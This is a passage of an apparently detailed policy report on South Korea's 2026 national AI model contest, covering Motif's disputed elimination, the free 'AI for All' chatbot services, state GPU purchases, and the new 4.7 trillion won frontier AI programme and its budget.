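The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, which is when a model does well on particular test questions without having learned the underlying skill. The ministry therefore did not count the suspicion against Motif. But an industry source pointed out to Seo that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, so it cannot tell what data the developer used.

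The finding makes crude cheating less likely, but Motif may still have concentrated on the kinds of task in the index at the expense of others. This would be legitimate, though it would mean that the score of 47 overstates the model's general ability. Motif came last on the state agency's tests, but only 0.7 points separated first from last, so this is little evidence either way. The critics reasonably demanded that Motif publish the model's performance before and after using the data, and those results would have been better evidence.

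### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted the result, but nine days later, on 27 August, it filed an objection (Yoo Sun-hee, 2026, *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'*). It asked for the detailed scores, the experts' reasons, a reassessment, and an answer on whether the user trial had been blind, but it did not want to return to the contest. It also complained that the scoring had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG to about four points (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

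Lee Seung-hyun defended the shrinking as a sensible correction, since nobody knows exactly what a difference of 16 points on the index means. But scaling scores in proportion doesn't correct anything, because 16 points out of 100 are the same as four out of 25. The formula did put much of the 25 points out of reach, since even Claude Opus 5 would have earned only about 15.

A different scoring formula could have changed the result. If the ministry had given the best Korean team all 25 points and scaled the other teams' scores to match, Motif would have finished with about 79 points and LG, the science minister's former employer, with about 78, so LG would have been cut. Scaling the scores to the world's best model would still have left Motif last, by about half a point. That formula fits the project's 95% target better, which weakens Motif's complaint.

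The ministry replied that the companies had agreed to the criteria and that it had published them in advance. This makes it harder to argue that officials designed the scoring to remove Motif. Kim Kyung-man, who heads AI policy at the ministry, said the review would focus on whether the procedure had been improper, according to Seo Hyo-bin.

On 10 September the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), which helps run the project, told Motif that it had dismissed the objection. Kim Dong-won wrote that the letter reportedly gave no reasons and that the ministry promised to explain them separately. The ministry had already met part of Motif's demand by publishing all four teams' scores. It had withheld them to protect the companies from harm, but released them within hours of the objection becoming public.

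### What should the last round measure?

Ahn Kwang-seob (2026) argued in *독파모 2차 평가가 남긴 것* that eliminating any of the four teams would have caused a row, because the government had never defined what kind of project this was. The experts Seo Hyo-bin consulted about the third round disagreed along similar lines.

Several wanted the marking to depend less on one benchmark. Lee Seung-hyun would use a foreign index only as a pass mark or for 20 to 30% of the points, because otherwise "the national budget" would be spent on climbing a foreign leaderboard. The index also uses only English text. Its 25 points are already within his range, so his proposal would not require changing its weight. Ahn wanted more benchmarks of different kinds, arguing that a good model does well wherever it is tested. His proposal would make it harder to tune models to the tests while keeping the measurement independent.

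A clearer definition of usability had wide support. Lee suggested measuring response times, running costs, how well the model works with other software, and trial results from industry and government. Park Seung-hee, an executive at Nara Knowledge Information, pointed out that users' impressions also depend on the interface and the tools around a model, and wanted the ministry to record which version and system they had tried. These changes would improve on asking people what they thought, though a company that already runs large services can more easily deliver low costs and fast responses.

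Kim Jang-hyun, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, asked for specific targets in advance, so that companies could prepare and accept the result. His request conflicts with the ministry's plan for a "moving target", which would let it adjust the criteria as AI changes. Announcing targets in advance also makes it easier for teams to train for the test. The ministry could address most of Kim's concern by announcing early the abilities it will test and the points for each, while keeping the actual questions secret.

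Kim and Ahn both wanted a way for eliminated teams to continue their work. Ahn said what happened to the losing teams over the next six months would prove, more than support for the winners, whether the government was serious about building an industry. On 18 August, Ryu had ruled out special help for Motif, although the team could apply to other programmes.

The ministry denied in late September that it would stop the third round, but had not published detailed criteria by 26 November. On that day a NIPA official said that the agency had settled the framework and direction. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reported in *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"* that NIPA would keep the broad structure, deepen the expert review and make the user trial fairer. NIPA avoided saying whether the trial would be blind, though an industry source had told Kim Dong-won earlier in the month that discussions were heading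 that way. The teams have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, so they have done much of the work without knowing exactly how it will be evaluated. The ministry plans to finish the evaluation in mid-February.

### AI for All

Public use of the models would be a better test of usability. Developers already use them to some extent. Ahn Kwang-seob counted 30,938 downloads of A.X K1 in a month, compared with 44,964 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a well-known Chinese model. But Koreans seldom came across domestic models in the services they used every day.

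The government's answer is AI for All, which is meant to give everyone in Korea free, unlimited use of chatbots and agents, much as Lee Jae-myung promised in his campaign. On 28 August the ministry chose consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao from six applicants. *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam Hyun-woo, 2026) lists their models, and *SKT 전화 vs KT 생활서비스 vs 카카오 카톡* (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026) describes how the consortia would reach people.

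| Operator | Main models | Ways to reach users |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2, with Solar Open2, Motif 3 and K-EXAONE 2.0 | Phone calls and text messages, as well as an app and website |
| KT | Its own Mi:dm K Pro 2.5, with Upstage's Solar Pro 4 and Motif 3 | Daum and partners' shopping and property services, plus an app and website |
| Kakao | Its own Kanana, with LG's Exaone and K-EXAONE 2.0 | The messenger KakaoTalk, with about 48 million users |

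Motif 3 is thus due to appear in two of the three services, ten days after the ministry marked it down for usability. The operators had to include other companies' models, so their choice does not prove the judges wrong. At least half of the models in each service must be Korean ones that meet the project's standard, and at least 30% must be Korean models from other companies. Foreign models may make up no more than 20%, Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표*. If these shares are based on the number of models rather than the requests they handle, an operator could meet the quotas and still send most requests to a foreign model.

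Naver stayed out, reportedly put off by the tight schedule and the obligation to use competitors' models. It also already offers its own free AI services.

Reports differ on the computing support. Nam wrote that the three operators would share 512 B200 GPUs in 2026, while Seo wrote that each would get 512. If they split the smaller number equally, each would have about 170 GPUs for a service meant for the whole population. From 2027 the government will also pay part of the cost of running the services nationwide, but Nam did not say how much.

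The operators began a closed test on 16 October (Yoo Sun-hee, 2026, *SKT·KT·카카오 '모두의 AI' 베타 돌입*). As of 5 December the services had not opened to the public, but the ministry had confirmed on 2 December that all three would launch on the 15th (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV*). The services are meant to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. SK Telecom, for instance, plans an agent that can phone a restaurant to make a booking, so the operators will have to handle personal information and prevent costly mistakes. The launch is planned for two months before the third round ends, so the ministry could consider which models people keep using. That would give SK Telecom an advantage, because it runs one of the services itself.

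## GPU purchases and the separate frontier programme (2025 to December 2026)

Each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 GPUs from the state. In spring 2026 the ministry began to doubt that this was enough, and it now plans a separate frontier programme with at least ten times as many GPUs, of a newer type. The National Assembly passed a budget that includes money for it on 2 December 2026. The ministry has yet to settle who will build the model, who will own it and how well it must perform.

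### GPUs bought, rented and promised

The state started buying GPUs before Lee took office. A supplementary budget in May 2025 provided 1.46 trillion won, and in July the ministry chose Naver Cloud, NHN Cloud and Kakao to buy and run about 13,000 GPUs, at an average of roughly 112 million won each. The ministry rented GPUs for the contest from SK Telecom and Naver Cloud instead.

On 31 October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs, up to 50,000 for the government and the rest, about four-fifths of the total, for Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor and Naver. The government also planned a national AI computing centre in South Jeolla Province with a consortium led by Samsung SDS. The centre was to have 15,000 GPUs by 2028.

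The contest uses a small fraction of these totals. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the National Assembly on 23 October 2026 that each company received about 1,000 GPUs (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*). In August, Ahn Se-jun put the cost of GPU support for the three teams at 120 billion won, or 40 billion each. That is about 40 million won per GPU for a round of roughly half a year.

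### Independence on American chips

Training a Korean model on Nvidia's processors at least partly replaces one dependence with another. If Nvidia or the American government cut off sales to Korea, Korea could still use the GPUs already in its data centres to run its models and train new ones for a few years, but it would fall behind as other countries bought faster processors. A cutoff would also hurt Nvidia, because SK Hynix and Samsung make much of the memory that its AI processors need.

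As well as buying GPUs, the government is funding Korean AI chips through three "mega projects" that also cover data-centre technology and AI for robots and machines. Funding for the three rises from 298 billion won in 2026 to 796 billion in the ministry's 2027 proposal, as Seo Hyo-bin (2026) reported in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*. The same proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for GPUs of the class of Nvidia's Vera Rubin, nearly five times the total for the three projects.

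FuriosaAI and Rebellions, the Korean designers in the contest's consortia, make chips mainly for running models that are already trained. Korean chips could therefore reduce dependence on foreign chips first in services such as chatbots, where most of the work is running a model. The 2027 budget increases that dependence for training, which the project exists to master.

### Why the ministry decided the contest was too small

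Second vice minister Ryu Je-myung dates the change of mind to April 2026, when the American company Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview. The ministry consulted companies and experts until the middle of June. Ryu told Lee Na-yeon that those consulted agreed AI competition had moved to another level since Mythos, and the ministry concluded that the contest was too small a response. Bae gave the National Assembly a more specific reason, that Korea needed a frontier model to respond to cybersecurity threats and tackle previously unsolved problems.

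The other complaint was about the contest's design, which divides GPUs among several teams and takes until 2027 to pick the finalists, so no single model gets most of the resources early on. Ryu said he had asked companies and experts whether more GPUs under the same system would close the gap. They told him that Korea had to concentrate its resources, according to Ahn Se-jun's account of the briefing.

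Some of the companies Ryu consulted were contestants that could expect to benefit from a bigger programme, which makes their agreement less convincing. The August results also complicate the case for scale, because Motif, a small company, topped the international index while the larger SK Telecom came third. Among Korean teams, more resources did not reliably produce a better model. But no Korean team has shown that it can catch up with the best American models on 1,000 GPUs.

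The ministry had heard by mid-June that the contest was too small, but it still eliminated Motif on 18 August under the existing system. Funding for the frontier programme first appeared in the budget proposal of 1 September. The Korea Herald reported the 4.7 trillion won programme a week later in *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026).

Park Jeong-ha, a lawmaker of the opposition People Power Party, asked who had made the decision. On 6 October Bae answered that he had proposed the programme himself and discussed it with the presidential office and the budget authorities (Seo Hyo-bin, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의"*). He said the plan was still at the stage of collecting ideas and that officials had not written up the minutes of some meetings. Park also asked for the draft budget that the ministry had sent to the budget authorities on 29 May, about two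 weeks before the consultations ended. Bae replied that the budget authorities opposed releasing it, but that Park's office could inspect it.

### What the money is for

Most of the 4.7 trillion won would go on processors.

| Item | Amount | What it should provide |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3.85 trillion won | 10,000 of the Vera Rubin class |
| Data | 800 billion won | About 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data |
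| People | 25 billion won | A programme for generative-AI specialists |
| Total | 4.675 trillion won | |

The GPUs work out at

$$\frac{3.85 \times 10^{12}}{10^{4}} = 385 \text{ million won}$$

each, or about $285,000. This is more than three times the average price in the 2025 purchase. Vera Rubin is a newer and faster type, and the sum presumably also covers servers and the network that connects them.

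This is almost ten times as many GPUs as SK Telecom planned to use for its first model, before counting any gain from newer processors.

The data budget is aimed more at quality than quantity. A trillion tokens is at most a tenth of what each of the three large first-round models trained on. The price of 0.8 won per token is too high for bulk web text, but makes more sense for material that specialists write or check, such as worked solutions and records of long tasks, which the Korean models needed most in August. The budget is also about 18 times what the ministry set aside for the contest's data in 2025.

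Only about half a percent of the total goes to people. Judging by the ministry's own case for the contest, the scarcest input may be engineers who have trained a very large model. If so, the builders will have to pay for most of them with private money.

### A frontier programme with a lower target

The contest's target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. At the October briefing, Ryu called this standard vague and said the ministry was discussing a more concrete one with experts. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* that Ryu said Korea could come close to China's top open models with about 5 trillion won from the state and a corresponding sum from companies. The Electronic Times described the somewhat higher aim of surpassing open models from Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

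Either way, the new programme may have a lower target than the old one. On the August index, matching the best Chinese open-weight model would have taken 84% of the world's best score, whereas the contest required 95%. Motif 3 was already not far below the Chinese model, and ahead of Moonshot's. These scores will be out of date by the time the new model is trained. Even so, an official target of "near China's best" needs a named set of tests and a date, or a team could meet it with a model little better than what Korea already has.

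The lower aim is realistic, but it fits poorly with the reason for the programme. If Mythos showed that Korea needs a frontier model for its cyber defences, a model on a par with Chinese open ones would still be well behind the systems that caused the alarm. Korean defenders could also download the Chinese models and run them on their own machines. The programme would add the ability to keep building such models in Korea, which the contest was also meant to provide.

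### Shares instead of grants

Bae at first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two finalists. He told the National Assembly that he dropped the idea because support would jump from about 1,000 GPUs per company to 10,000 or more, and people could accuse the government of favouring particular firms. The ministry therefore decided to hold a new call, open to companies outside the contest, and to buy shares instead of giving grants.

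Equity gives the state a claim on profits, which Ryu said the public could ultimately share (Nam Hyun-woo, 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). It also exposes the state to losses, so the state-owned Korea Development Bank will review the finances. Bae said in late October that the ministry had not decided whether to set up a special purpose company, a separate firm that would exist only to develop the model.

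The private share is also unclear. Ryu spoke of a sum corresponding to the state's, which suggests about 5 trillion won, while Park described a plan with 11 trillion won of private money and a total of 16 trillion. If all investors paid the same price per share, the government would own about half of the company in the first case and about 30% in the second. The difference matters because the programme is supposed to secure national control of AI. Ryu also said that the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow foreign investors.

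Park objected that a company with 16 trillion won of capital could become a privileged monopoly, and that the government might press businesses to contribute. Bae's new call only partly addresses the monopoly concern, because an open competition can still end with one very large winner. The need for private money also limits how open the competition can be. Ryu wants startups to have a fair chance, but a firm of Motif's size could hardly raise trillions of won itself and would probably have to join a bigger company's consortium.

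The 150 trillion won Public Growth Fund, financed by the state and private investors, is another public source of capital. It expects to invest over 10 trillion won in AI-related sectors in 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *Public Growth Fund to invest over W10tr in key AI-related sectors* (2026). If the ministry let money from this fund count toward the private share, taxpayers would carry more of the risk than the 4.7 trillion won figure suggests.

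### What the National Assembly passed

The government planned to pay for the frontier programme, including purchases of Nvidia chips, from its proposed Future Response Fund. The fund was meant to save and invest unusually high tax revenue from the semiconductor boom.

The fund was the main dispute in the 2027 budget. The People Power Party objected that it would widen the government's discretion and weaken the Assembly's control over spending. According to Cho Jung-hoon (2026), in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안*, the compromise kept the fund but lowered from 30% to 20% the share of its main spending items that the government may change without a vote. The Assembly then passed the budget by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions. Cho also reports that the smaller Rebuilding Korea Party complained that the two big parties had settled the matter in private.

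Project spending through the fund fell from 45.4 trillion won in the government's proposal to 39 trillion because the Assembly moved 11 projects, including child allowances, youth housing and the relocation of public institutions, to the general budget and other funds (Lim Yong-woo, 2026, *201.5조 '미래대응기금' 닻 올렸지만…2029년 초과세수 끊기면 나랏빚 우려*). The reduction did not come at the expense of AI development, which falls under the fund's account for growth industries. That account kept 13.7 trillion won.

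The frontier programme appears to have kept its funding. Kim Dong-won (2026) reports in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* that the ministry's AI budget stayed at 9.4 trillion won, with 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data and talent to start developing a top-level model. The difference from 4.7 trillion is probably rounding, since the items in the proposal add up to 4.675 trillion and the smaller figure was already used for Bae's programme in October.

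Money for later years is less certain. Lim reported that the National Assembly Budget Office expects tax revenue to exceed its long-term trend in 2027 and 2028, but not in 2029 or 2030. The fund will have 129 trillion won in reserve, so it could keep paying for a while. But a model near the frontier needs a successor within about a year, and the government has budgeted for one large GPU purchase but not for replacements.

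### Should Korea run both programmes?

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, told Lee Gyu-lee that once a Korean frontier model exists, companies and public institutions will probably prefer it to the contest's models. He questioned whether the government should continue the contest merely to keep to its policy. He credited the contest with advancing Korean technology, but thought concentrating resources on the frontier could now be more effective.

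Bae replies that the programmes serve different needs, with the contest's models for everyday work in industry and public services and the frontier model for harder problems and national security. This division has a practical basis, because only the contest's models exist now. In the longer run, Lee's point is stronger than Bae allows, because developers can use a large model's output to train smaller, cheaper ones, so one successful programme could supply both kinds.

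The stated goals also overlap. Bae told the National Assembly in October that the third round should bring the teams' models closer to the open-weight models used around the world. Ryu's reference point for the frontier programme is China's top open models, which are the best of that group.

Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University asked for a clear definition of the frontier model's purpose and timeline. He also suggested that the government consider upgrading existing models and avoid paying twice for datasets and other resources. Duplicate GPU spending is a minor problem. At the third round's cost, giving two finalists 1,000 GPUs each throughout 2027 would take about 160 billion won, or some 3% of the frontier budget. Competition between the two programmes for the same engineers is a greater danger, because the country cannot simply buy more engineers as it can GPUs.

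Others worry that concentrating resources will leave out smaller companies and young researchers. Ko Byung-chul, a computer scientist at Keimyung University, told Kim that the government should publish its rules for distributing GPUs early and reserve some for smaller companies and university laboratories. He also wanted public bodies to be the first customers of Korean AI companies, because startups without a sales record struggle to win customers. Kim Kee-eung of KAIST, who heads a national AI research hub, asked the government not to forget young researchers and students while it tries to catch up. The ministry could easily require student members in the frontier programme, as it did in the contest.

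### The clash of timetables

Companies have complained most about uncertainty over their status. Jie Ye-eun (2026) reported in *Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* that Ryu told the 2 October briefing the ministry would "evolve" the contest's goal toward frontier models and put industrial use on a separate track. This sounded as if the contest would merge with the frontier programme, but the ministry clarified the same night that the frontier programme was new and separate. It said it would still choose two contest finalists in February and give them the planned support.

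The two schedules nevertheless run into each other.

| Date | The contest | The frontier programme |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Teams improve their models | Call for applicants, after the budget vote |
| End of January 2027 | Third round ends | |
| February 2027 | Evaluation ends in mid-month, with two finalists | Selection, at the earliest |
| March 2027 | Fourth stage of support | Start |
| End of 2027 | Support for the finalists ends | |

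An industry figure who had served as an expert judge in the contest told Lee Na-yeon that launching a new programme before the old one's final evaluation was bound to confuse the companies. The timing makes some sense because Ryu plans to use the third-round results in choosing the frontier builders, but LG, SK Telecom and Upstage may have to prepare bids and find well-funded partners in the last weeks before the final evaluation.

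They also do not know how much winning the first would help them in the second. Ryu said the finalists could legitimately expect some benefit and that the ministry was considering an incentive or priority for them. He added that this must not distort the use of the money, and that the ministry had to be fair to outside companies with better technology. Both considerations are sensible, but they conflict, and a company deciding how much to spend on the third round needs to know which will prevail. Yoo Sun-hee (2026), in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에*, complained in mid-October that the selection criteria, the form of support and the benefits to companies were still unclear.

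Asked whether such changes damaged trust in government policy, Ryu told Lee Na-yeon that AI was moving faster than anybody had expected and that the government had a duty to explain why it changed course. For the third round, he plans to have the companies confirm in writing that they understand the criteria. This may prevent another dispute like Motif's, but the government could still change its plans after the companies sign.

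In early October, Ryu's ministry expected to publish an outline of the frontier programme's application criteria within the month and to open the call as soon as the budget passed. The call does not appear to have opened by 5 December. If the ministry keeps to a February selection, applicants will have about two months to form a consortium, agree on ownership and raise the private money.
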